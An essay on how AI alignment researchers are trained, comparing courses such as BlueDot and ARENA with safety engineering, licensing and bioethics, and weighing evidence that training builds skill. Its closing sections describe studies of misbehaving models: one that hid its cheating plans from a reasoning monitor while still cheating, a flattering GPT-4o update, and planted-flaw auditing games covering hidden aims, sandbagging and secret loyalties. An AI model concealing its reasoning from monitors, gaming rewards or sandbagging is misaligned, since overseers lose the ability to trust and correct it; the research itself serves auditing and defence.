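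The training organisation BlueDot Impact started in 2022 with large courses on alignment. By 2025 it had trained about 5,000 people in technical safety, AI policy and biosecurity. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) takes far fewer people, and had 29 participants in London in January and February 2026. Student groups also run courses at many universities, including MIT.

| Course | Length | Main activity | Topics |
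|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's technical course | Six units | Reading and group discussion | Why alignment is hard, safer training, detecting problems, limiting harm, ways to contribute |
| ARENA | Five weeks, the first optional | Programming exercises and a project | Neural networks, interpretability, reinforcement learning, evaluations |
| MIT AI Alignment's introductory course | Eight weeks | Reading in small groups | Machine learning, AI trends, how goals go wrong, technical methods, policy |

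ARENA is the closest to a laboratory course. Its students write a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, from scratch. They then take a small model apart to find out how it performs a simple task, such as continuing a phrase it has already seen. Next they train models using rewards and design tests of what a language model can and will do. The summer 2026 timetable leaves the last week for a project.

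MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) starts from concepts instead. It separates outer alignment (whether the goal set in training matches what people intended) from inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that goal). Suppose developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera sees no dirt. If the robot learns to cover the camera, the reward was wrong, which is an outer failure. If they instead reward it correctly, but train it in a building where all the dirt is brown, and it learns to remove brown things rather than dirt, that is an inner failure.

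The textbooks are broader. The *AI Safety Atlas*, from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, builds up the subject one concept at a time. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, also covers malicious use and draws on established fields, including safety engineering. Harvard also has a graduate course on AI safety.

These courses largely agree that a newcomer should understand how neural networks learn, why training can produce the wrong behaviour, how to look for it inside a model, and how to test for it from outside. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* is by a software engineer who had already read about the field but still found entire areas of it new, such as threat models and evaluation. A six-unit survey is useful to someone like that even if it teaches few skills.

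### What the courses leave out

Alignment has no field-wide reference curriculum like the one systems engineers have. Each organisation decides for itself what students should know when they arrive and when they leave. If one applicant has finished BlueDot's course and another has finished ARENA, a mentor can tell what they studied, but not which of them can run a sound experiment.

The organisers have other aims besides teaching. One of ARENA's four criteria for success is improving participants' machine-learning skills. The others are recruiting good people, introducing them to the community and speeding up their move into AI safety jobs. Participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, which is some evidence that the course was well run but not that participants became skilled. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a "talent pipeline", in which staff look for promising participants,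 introduce them to employers and give some of them small grants. The MIT group sets no work outside its weekly meetings.

The biggest gap is probably practice doing research over a longer period. A week is long enough to extend a known result, but rarely to choose a question, discover that the first experiment was misleading and start again. Newcomers mostly have to learn this later from a mentor. Systems engineers had a similar problem, and when they wrote their curriculum they dealt with it partly by expecting students to have worked before enrolling.

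The courses also teach methods mostly one at a time. A developer deciding whether to release a model may have a reassuring interpretability result, a worrying evaluation and a monitor that catches most misbehaviour. Somebody has to judge whether these together are enough to justify release, much as the systems engineer had to compare the hangar door with the motors. A student could do well in every week of ARENA without facing such a decision.

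### How quickly the material dates

Course material on alignment can go out of date within months. For its May 2026 course, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science and new exercises on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for example by running code the model wrote. ARENA's announcement of eight new exercise sets includes two methods for reading a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests for a particular pattern in that activity, such as one that appears when the model processes a false statement. An activation oracle is a second model that answers questions about the activity in ordinary language.

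ARENA also split its chapter on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, and moved the parts into new sections. It still recommends doing the exercise on building a transformer before any of the new sets. That exercise is still recognisable from a few years ago, but most of what follows it has changed.

BlueDot decided to redesign its courses in 2025 after its staff concluded from OpenAI's o3 model that AI was progressing faster. It first interviewed more than 50 experts. A job advert on Effective Altruism's website for the head of its technical course lists keeping the content current as one of the duties. Systems engineers, by contrast, were still citing a ten-year-old curriculum in 2025.

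The concepts change more slowly. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment changed the title of its unit on the trajectory of AI to "Trends & Timelines" but kept the same description. The units on outer and inner alignment, terms researchers have used since 2019, stayed in place.

A written body of knowledge for alignment could therefore start with what has lasted: how models learn, the known ways that training goes wrong, and how to tell a real effect from a mistake in the experiment. Techniques such as activation oracles could go in a wiki, with a date on each page and a named person responsible for removing the page when a better technique appears. Goode and Machol's example suggests that people could write this body of knowledge without waiting for a general theory.

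Alignment researchers would need to find time to write a curriculum. The Department of Defense paid for the systems engineering project because it wanted the graduates, and the project could draw on a field with decades of practitioners. In alignment, the people who could write a curriculum are largely the same experienced researchers who supervise newcomers, so time they spent debating a draft would leave less for supervision.

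## How laws, accreditation and licences create demand for trained people

A university that has a curriculum still needs a reason to open the course, and a law can supply one. Suppose a state requires every public swimming pool to have a trained lifeguard on duty. Pool owners cannot judge a stranger's rescue skills in an interview, so they ask for a certificate that the state inspector will accept. People who want the job then pay for lessons, and swimming schools teach whatever the certificate's examiners test.

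How much demand a rule creates for trained people depends largely on its wording. If the state had only ordered pools to display a safety notice, the owners would have bought a sign. Hospital accreditors' rules on ethics committees fell in between, because a hospital needed a committee but could fill it with people who had no training in ethics.

In safety engineering, the steps that led from laws to training courses took most of the twentieth century. American software engineers skipped the early steps and began with an exam for a licence that hardly anyone needed. The exam was discontinued after six years.

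### Inspectors and insurers

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 created posts for four factory inspectors, whose main job was to enforce limits on children's working hours. In 1877 Massachusetts required factory owners to put guards on belts, shafts and gears, and other American states followed. But there were few inspectors, and an injured worker usually had to sue and prove that the employer was at fault.

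Workers' compensation laws gave employers a stronger reason to prevent injuries. Wisconsin's law of 1911 was the first in the United States to last, and most states had one by 1920. Employers now had to pay for injuries whoever was at fault, and many of them bought insurance. Preventing injuries saved insurers money on claims, so they sent out their own inspectors. In 1911, the year the Triangle fire killed 146 garment workers in New York, some of these inspectors founded the society that later became the American Society of Safety Engineers.

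Workers' compensation laws created demand for safety engineers without requiring anyone to hire them. The laws made injuries expensive, and insurers found that hiring inspectors cost less than paying claims.

### From aircraft to missiles

In 1952 the University of Southern California (USC) set up what it describes as the first aviation safety programme at a major research university. The programme taught short courses to working professionals, many of them from government agencies and companies' flight departments, and gave a certificate to those who completed 200 hours. USC did not plan to offer a degree, because a student with all the coursework but no aviation experience would not have found a job. The programme now offers 27 courses to over 1,000 students a year, so it passes the survival test.

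Aviation had long relied on "fly-fix-fly", in which engineers fly an aircraft, fix whatever fails and fly it again. System Safety for the 21st Century's *The History of System Safety* points out that this does not work for a nuclear missile, which has to be safe the first time. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) adds that makers of commercial aircraft and chemical plants changed their designs slowly, while military and space engineers kept introducing unproven technology that they had little chance to test.

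When contractors developed the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, nobody was separately responsible for the safety of the whole system. Four Atlas missiles exploded in their silos during exercises in 1963 and 1964. The Air Force had already published a guide to system safety for ballistic missiles in 1962, and it published general safety requirements for contractors in 1963. In December 1963, Roger Lockwood of USC founded a professional body, now the International System Safety Society. The Department of Defense issued its own standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969.

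The customer's requirement came first, and USC later added a certificate for engineers and managers responsible for system safety. Its core courses cover system safety, software safety and human error, according to USC's *System Safety Certificate*.

### What MIL-STD-882 obliges a contractor to do

The standard binds a contractor when the government writes it into a contract. The contractor must then list the hazards of its system, estimate the risk of each, reduce the risks and check that the reductions work. A government official must formally accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it, and a greater risk requires a more senior official. The International System Safety Society's *System Safety Reference Documents* lists the versions of the standard up to version E, which dates from May 2012.

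Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is over the life of the equipment. In version E, "catastrophic" includes any death, "critical" includes permanent partial disability, "marginal" means an injury that makes someone miss at least a day of work, and "negligible" means anything less. The probabilities below are the examples in the standard's appendix.

| Probability over the equipment's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
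|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a hydraulic lift raises heavy crates on to a launcher. If a hose bursts, the crate could fall and kill someone underneath, so the hazard counts as catastrophic. The engineers estimate a 0.5% chance of such a death over the lift's life, which counts as occasional, a combination that makes the risk high.

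They add a valve that locks the lift when the pressure drops. In tests it fails one time in 100, which cuts the chance of a death to 50 in a million. The hazard is now remote, but the risk is still serious because a falling crate would be just as deadly. They then add a sensor that stops the lift when somebody walks underneath. If the sensor also fails one time in 100, the chance of a death falls to 0.5 in a million and the risk falls to medium, a level the programme's own manager can accept.

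The last step is correct only if the valve and the sensor fail independently. If both tend to freeze in cold weather, the true chance could be close to 50 in a million, and a more senior official should have made the decision. A clerk could fill in the table, but it takes an engineer to recognise that cold could disable both parts. The government can also require a safety plan that describes the qualifications of the contractor's key safety staff, which can create demand for trained people as well as documents.

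### The 1970 Act and a voluntary certificate

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The Act also created two agencies (AIHA, 2025). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes and enforces the rules. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research and pays for training, under what it describes as a mandate to provide "an adequate supply of qualified personnel" (NIOSH, 2024).

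Yet the Act does not require an ordinary employer to hire a safety specialist, though some of OSHA's rules come close. For example, a "competent person" who can recognise hazards and has the authority to correct them must inspect a trench on a building site every day. The employer chooses this person and needs no certificate as proof of competence. Germany went further in 1973, with a law that requires employers to appoint safety specialists who have specified qualifications.

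American employers who want a safety specialist can look for a Certified Safety Professional, a title awarded by a board founded in 1969. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and four years of safety experience, and they usually have to pass two exams. Graduates of degrees that the board recognises can skip the first exam, which gives universities a reason to teach what the board wants. ABET, the main American accreditor of engineering degrees, also accredits degrees in safety.

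The certificate is far from universal. *National Assessment of the Occupational Safety and Health Workforce* (McAdams, Kerwin and colleagues, 2011) surveyed employers about their specialists with at least a bachelor's degree and about the people they planned to hire.

| Field | Specialists certified in their main field | Employers that would require certification of all new hires | Employers that would require it of none |
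|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 28% | 36% | 49% |
| Industrial hygiene (controlling dust, fumes and noise) | 66% | 56% | 30% |
| Occupational health nursing | 57% | 67% | 27% |
| Occupational medicine | 67% | 80% | 13% |

Certification was least common in safety, where employers were also least likely to insist on it. The estimates are rough, and employers may find it easier to insist on a certificate when most applicants already have one. But a credential can become fairly common without legal backing, as long as a good share of employers want it.

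### Whether universities trained enough people

NIOSH commissioned the survey partly to find out whether there were enough graduates. Employers expected to hire 25,078 safety and health specialists over five years, while universities expected to produce just under 13,000. McAdams and colleagues concluded that the country seemed to need more graduates.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because only 34.5% of employers responded, and the 95% confidence interval for expected hires runs from 11,368 to 38,788. At the lower end, graduates would have outnumbered jobs. ISHN's *The jobs are out there*, a trade magazine column, called the projected hiring "grossly exaggerated". Leemann (2012) argued in a follow-up, *The workforce numbers game*, that the survey had miscalculated both supply and demand. ISHN's *Does industry value safety* suggests that employers might exaggerate because a company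 with no plans to hire safety staff would look irresponsible.

McAdams and colleagues thought their figure was more likely to be too low than too high. They counted employers who could not give a number as planning no hires, and they left out most small firms. The survey also took place when unemployment was high.

A more basic problem is that hires include people moving between existing jobs. The existing workforce was about 48,660 by the survey's estimate. If a tenth of them moved to another employer each year, employers would make more than 24,000 hires in five years without needing any graduates. McAdams and colleagues acknowledge that many of the posts would go to people already in the field or to people without safety training, but the survey did not measure how many.

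### The training centres in 2025 and 2026

Congress decides each year how much to spend on training the people the Act calls for. NIOSH supports 18 university centres, including one at Harvard that dates from 1977, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *NIOSH cuts threaten worker health and safety, say experts*. AUPOHS's *NIOSH Education & Research Centers* (2026), a flyer in which the universities' association asks Congress for money, reports that the centres enrol 1,200 academic trainees a year and that 95% have jobs in the field when they graduate.

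One centre, at the University of Washington, receives $1.8 million a year. The money supports 20 to 25 graduate students and short courses for about 4,000 professionals, according to Portside's *Federal Cuts Put Washington State Workplace Safety Research at Risk*.

In 2025 the government moved to lay off roughly 90% of NIOSH's staff. *NIOSH Faces Uncertain Future as AIHA Pushes for Funding Restoration* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2025) reports that some centres got only one-year grant extensions. Marissa Baker, deputy director of the Washington centre, told Cascade PBS (republished by Portside) that she expected only one more year of funding. Her university had also stopped letting staff spend a promised grant before the money arrived.

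Much of this was soon reversed. In January 2026 the government revoked the layoff notices, and in February Congress approved $32 million for the centres, according to UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*. But in April the health department proposed cutting the centres' entire budget for 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Department of Health and Human Services proposes trimming NIOSH programs*.

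In June a House committee approved $311.2 million for NIOSH, while the White House wanted $92.2 million (Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*). This was $55.6 million less than in 2026, but the committee cut a separate research budget by slightly more than that, so it seems to have spared the centres. In September NIOSH awarded one of them $8.5 million to continue training through 2031 (Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Awards $8.5 Million for Occupational Safety and Health Training* (2026)). The Senate committee had released its own bill by 18 November, seven weeks into the financial year (KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026)).

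Employers had the same general duty to protect their workers throughout. The law sustained demand for specialists, but it did not guarantee universities the money to admit new doctoral students.

### A licence for software engineers

American states license engineers. A city will not usually approve plans for a bridge unless a licensed engineer has sealed them, so firms that design bridges need licensed staff. But most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, an exemption that covers much of the software industry.

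In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE (2018), the national society of licensed engineers. The Texas board at first accepted experience alone, but it ended that route in 2006. From then until 2013, applicants had to take an exam in another branch of engineering.

The ACM, a large international computing society, opposed licensing software engineers. Its council called licensing premature in 1999, and in 2000 the ACM withdrew from its joint work on the profession with the IEEE Computer Society, including a project to write a body of knowledge. The ACM argued that nobody yet knew enough about producing reliable software for a licence to assure the public that an engineer's software would be reliable. The computer scientist David Parnas disagreed. He thought there was a core of knowledge that software engineers should have, and that the public needed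 protection from people who lacked it.

The IEEE Computer Society carried on, and from 2007 it campaigned for licensing with NSPE, IEEE-USA and the Texas board. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state boards wrote letters supporting a national exam. NCEES, the organisation that sets engineering exams for the states, first offered the exam in 2013.

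Few people took the NCEES software engineering exam. NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings and 19 registrations for April 2018. Under its rules, NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it ended the software exam after April 2019. One set of NCEES pass rates lists 16 first-time candidates for software and 1,608 for electrical power. Nuclear engineering had only 25, but it is a small occupation, while more than a million Americans develop software.

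### Why nobody wanted it

Part of the problem was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which, IEEE-USA points out, many competent software engineers had no preparation. But people put up with inconvenient exams when a job depends on them. Civil engineers study for theirs because a licensed engineer has to seal the plans. A programmer who got the licence could apply for the same jobs as before, and few employers cared about it.

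The ACM's objection explains the low numbers less well. Programmers have long taken exams from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft, on products that may be obsolete within a few years, because employers ask for the certificates. People will take an exam on knowledge that is incomplete or soon out of date if it helps them get work.

The objection is much stronger as an argument against states requiring the licence. If Texas had ordered every hospital to buy software only from licensed engineers, thousands of people would have taken the exam. But patients would have been safer only if those who passed wrote safer software, and nobody had shown that they did. The two explanations are also connected, since a legislature has little reason to require a licence that a leading society in the field considers premature.

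### Which AI rules require a trained person

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a company that uses a "high-risk" system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. The company decides who is competent. The rule will mostly create work for people such as recruiters who have learned when to distrust a ranking, and much less for alignment researchers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in many cases until December 2027.

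The Act's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models are closer to alignment work. These developers must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act doesn't specify what training the people who do this work should have.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to use "adequately qualified" outside evaluators, who must know the risk in question and have experience testing models. There are exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

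California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, mainly requires large developers to produce documents. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework, so the developer needs people to do the work the framework describes. But the developer writes the framework and chooses the staff. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require it to use any. An earlier bill would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

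In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The government needs skilled testers to use this access, and developers need staff who can respond to them. However, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were withholding the details in early November, and universities cannot design courses around the tests without those details.

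None of these rules names a credential for alignment work, and no established one exists. A legislator who wanted to require trained people now would have to describe the skills, as the European code does, and let developers or regulators judge who has them. The code's exception for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one could then help measure supply. Frequent reports of failed searches would be better evidence of a shortage than a survey of hiring plans, though regulators would have to check who had applied and why developers had turned them down.

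## Whether the training makes people better at the work

Laws and employers can create jobs for trained people whether or not the training works. In bioethics, systems engineering and safety engineering, researchers have mostly run tests similar to the performance test, checking, for example, whether a service helps patients or whether well-organised projects finish on time.

### When experience produces skill

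*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that people develop skilled intuition only when their surroundings contain reliable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on this even though they had expected to disagree about experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting bad intuitive judgements, and Klein had spent his studying good ones.

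Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. Klein found that experienced fire commanders usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and change it if they foresee a problem. This works because a burning building usually shows some warning signs before it collapses, and a commander sees many fires.

Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Philip Tetlock studied forecasts by highly educated experts for about fifteen years and found them no more accurate over the long term than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because history depends on too many accidents.

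Training does improve shorter-term forecasts, and the evidence for this is better than most fields have for their own training. In tournaments that began in 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues asked volunteers to forecast events that were mostly less than a year away. They gave a randomly chosen group less than an hour of training in probability, and its forecasts were roughly 6–11% more accurate than those of the untrained group in each of four years.

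Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his talent.

Even experts are usually skilled at only some parts of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud, and may not notice the difference because confidence is a bad guide to accuracy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

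### What written instructions leave out

Around 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and several British laboratories tried to build their own. Collins (1974) interviewed researchers at seven of them for *The TEA Set*. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or had hired someone from such a laboratory.

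In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives one reason that visiting a successful laboratory helped people build a working laser. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, and someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and the laser would not work. Visitors saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and built one too, whether or not they knew why it mattered.

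Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but do not, or cannot, put into words. Some of what the experts believed was also wrong. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British group could not machine them that precisely, but an American group used aluminium banister rail with complete success.

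Some of what the articles left out was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. British universities saw one another as competitors, and some answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that newcomers need contact with people who can do the work, but weaker evidence that the skill could not have been written down.

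Some nurses in intensive care for newborn babies could tell that a baby had an infection before the blood test was positive, but could not explain how. Interviewers went through particular cases with them and wrote down a list of signs, including some that were not in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Kahneman and Klein say that a course for new nurses based on this list spread widely, but they do not report whether the nurses who took it caught more infections.

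Laser builders find out whether they were right by seeing whether the laser works, and nurses find out from a blood test that comes back within days. A newcomer to either field can therefore tell which teachers are worth copying.

### Trials of ethics consultation

Bioethics has had randomised trials, which is unusual for a field in the humanities. The best known, by Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues, took place in intensive care units at seven American hospitals. Each patient's care involved a conflict over values, such as whether to continue life support. The researchers assigned 278 patients to an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care.

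AHRQ, the federal agency that supported the trial, reports that death rates were the same in both groups and that 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives asked found the consultations helpful. The main difference was among patients who died before leaving hospital. Those in the consultation group spent an average of 6.5 days on a ventilator, compared with 8.2 days in the other, according to Nanavaty's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*. Schneiderman's team counted the shorter time as a benefit because the treatment had not saved these patients, though a family that wanted the extra days might disagree.

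Two later trials gave conflicting results. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues sent a trained bioethicist to patients who had been in intensive care for five days, before anyone had recognised a conflict. In *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* (2014), Chen, Chu and colleagues studied patients in Taiwan whose doctors or nurses had asked for help.

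| Trial | Patients | When the consultant became involved | Hospital stay with a consultation | Hospital stay without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US hospitals, 2003 | 551 | After a conflict appeared | 8.7 days | 11.6 days |
| One San Francisco hospital, 2013 | 384 | After five days in intensive care | 23 days | 21 days |
| One Taiwanese hospital, 2014 | 62 | After staff asked for help | 25 days | 70 days |

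The American figures cover only patients who died in hospital, while the Taiwanese figures cover everyone in the trial. The San Francisco difference could easily be due to chance. One plausible reading is that a consultant helps when there is a dispute to settle and makes little difference otherwise. But only 108 patients in the San Francisco trial died, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The Taiwanese result looks almost too good. Chen and colleagues report that 85% of the consultation group reached agreement about the goal of care, compared with 24% of the others, but they measured agreement differently in each group. A case with a consultation counted as agreement if someone followed one of the consultant's suggested options, while a case without one counted only if the family and the staff agreed. The staff also knew which patients had a consultant.

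Cochrane's *Can ethical case interventions improve healthcare?* (2019) reviewed four trials with 1,165 patients and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. None of the trials measured anyone's competence in ethics. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 studies of all kinds and found that few used validated measures and that the consultants' credentials varied considerably.

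The trials also have a more basic limitation as evidence about bioethics training, because they compared having a consultant with not having one. The consultants in Taiwan had doctorates and over ten years of clinical training, and they also took at least 20 hours of ethics courses a year. A patient, experienced doctor with enough time but no ethics courses might have calmed the same family. To find out, a hospital would have to send trained ethicists to half of its disputes and equally senior staff without the training to the other half.

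A Swedish trial, reported in *Effects of ethics communication in health care* (Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund, 2025), came a little closer to testing training. It involved nine hospital wards that already had staff with basic ethics training. On five randomly chosen wards, these staff learned a five-step method for leading discussions of difficult cases, then held one discussion a month for six months. Their colleagues rated their ward's ethical climate higher than staff on the other four wards rated theirs, but reported no less moral distress (the strain of being unable to act on one's values). Only 58 people completed all the questionnaires, and they knew which group they were in.

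### Systems engineering and project results

Researchers can't randomly assign systems engineers to projects such as fighter aircraft, so they have relied on surveys. *The Business Case for Systems Engineering Study* (Elm and Goldenson, 2012) surveyed developers about 148 projects. It scored each project's systems engineering by the quantity and quality of products such as plans and requirements documents. It also scored how well each project met its budget, schedule and technical requirements. The table gives the share of projects with high performance.

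| Amount of systems engineering | All projects | Less challenging projects | More challenging projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 23% | 8% |
| Middle | 24% | 23% | 26% |
| High | 57% | 52% | 62% |

Elm and Goldenson summarise the relationship with a statistic called gamma, which was 0.49 for all projects. Among pairs of projects that differ on both scores, gamma is the share in which the project with more systems engineering performed better, minus the share in which it performed worse. A value of 0.49 means that the project with more systems engineering performed better in about three-quarters of these pairs.

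The relationship between the practice and the result is strong, and it is stronger for difficult projects, where coordination should matter most. But the same people reported both. Suppose two projects have equally good requirements documents, and one finishes two years late. Its manager remembers months of arguments about requirements and rates the documents as poor, while the other manager remembers a success and rates them as good. A survey of many such managers would show a strong relationship even if the documents had made no difference.

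The sample may also have favoured systems engineering, since Elm and Goldenson found respondents partly through INCOSE and other professional bodies that promote it. Well-run companies probably write better plans and also finish more projects on time for other reasons, such as keeping experienced staff. Prior experience had a gamma of 0.36, higher than some systems engineering practices, including risk management at 0.21.

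The survey covered project practices and did not compare staff who had studied systems engineering with staff who had learned it at work. The best evidence on that comparison is still an impression from the 2010 workshop that the two groups differ little after four years.

### Safety work and the safety of work

The effect of training is harder to measure for safety engineers, because their success is the absence of accidents. Suppose that a chemical plant has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation on average, and that hiring a trained safety engineer halves the risk. If a government follows 100 plants with such engineers and 100 without for ten years, it should expect about half an accident in the first group and one in the second. In slightly more than half of such experiments, the plants without trained engineers would have no more accidents than the plants with them. For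 a reasonably reliable answer, the government would need about 45 accidents in the untrained group, which would take about 450 years with the same number of plants.

Companies therefore count what they can, such as minor injuries, completed inspections and hours of training. These counts can be poor predictors of disaster. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, which killed eleven people, executives were visiting the rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work.

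Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define safety work as everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits, forms and meetings. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. Because this is extremely difficult to demonstrate, organisations substitute evidence of safety work. Rae and Provan see some use in this, since a company that could not show regulators and customers that it was doing enough would have to stop operating. But a safety engineer could become very good at reassuring regulators and customers without making anyone safer.

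In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety professionals at work and found that they concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety to others. The professionals often could not state the objective of a task, and they did not draw on safety science. In *Caught in the middle*, Provan and Woods write that 30 years of research shows safety professionals largely failing at their basic purpose, which is to foresee changing risks and get people to act before someone is harmed.

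These criticisms come from a small, overlapping group of researchers, and an ethnographer sees only a few workplaces. A professional who spends the week on forms may also be doing what the employer asks, in which case better training would change little. Still, nobody seems to have good evidence that certified safety staff prevent more accidents than equally experienced uncertified staff.

### What feedback alignment researchers get

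Alignment researchers face both kinds of conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe. A researcher who builds a tool to detect a model's false statements can test it on labelled examples and learn within minutes how often it is right. But when a developer releases a model after a safety review and nothing terrible happens, the reviewers learn little, because the model might have been harmless anyway.

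Some of the feedback alignment researchers get is misleading. In 2025, OpenAI researchers took a model that had been cheating on coding tasks and trained it with a penalty whenever a monitor detected plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning its plans but kept cheating, so a researcher who looked only at the monitor would have concluded that the training was working.

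An episode at OpenAI also suggests that testers' intuition might be useful. In April 2025 the company released an update that made its model GPT-4o so flattering that it withdrew the update within days. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They may have had a real skill, but to know, one would need to count how often testers feel the same about models that turn out to be fine.

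### Models with planted flaws

Airports have partly solved a similar problem. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a security officer could work for decades without seeing one, so the X-ray machine sometimes adds an image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag. The officer soon finds out whether he missed it, and the airport can measure how often he spots these images.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something comparable in 2025, which they called an auditing game. They wrote documents describing 52 invented quirks in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the quirks. The model began to exploit the rest as well, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.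 The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim.

Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded searched its training data, tried to provoke odd behaviour, and looked inside it with sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only chat with the model, and failed. Four teams are too few for this to be more than a demonstration, and it is better evidence about the value of access to a model's internals and training data than about the teams' skill.

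Later versions changed the players and the flaws:

- In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.
- In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and partners published a game about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another could not reliably tell which. Training a model on a single correct answer did bring back a sandbagger's full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too.
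- In February 2026 researchers released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator tried different tools on them, and some tools that did well in isolation did not help the investigator find more flaws.

The exercise is attractive for training people because a newcomer can attempt one model after another and learn the right answer each time. Few other exercises in alignment combine realistic work with quick, clear feedback. Including honest models also matters, because without them a student could get full marks by always reporting a problem.

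### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Critics object that a deliberately planted flaw may be much easier to find than one that emerged by accident over months of training, and there is good evidence for this. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow topic leaves obvious traces in its internal activity, even when it processes unrelated text, and that an auditor can identify the topic from those traces. Students who practised on such models might learn to spot signs of planting and then miss a natural flaw. The AuditBench results also support the objection, since flaws planted with written documents were easier to find than those planted with examples of the behaviour.

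Defenders reply that an exercise can be graded only if somebody knows the answer, and that researchers can plant behaviors more realistically. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary training text made the traces of planting fainter. AuditBench varied the method of planting, so a technique that works on only one kind of model gets a low score.

A better reply would be to add natural flaws that developers have already found. For example, OpenAI could give outside teams the withdrawn version of GPT-4o and its predecessor without telling them which was which. If people who did well on planted flaws also did well on these, the planted ones would be a reasonable substitute. However, few such cases are documented, and they include only flaws that somebody noticed.

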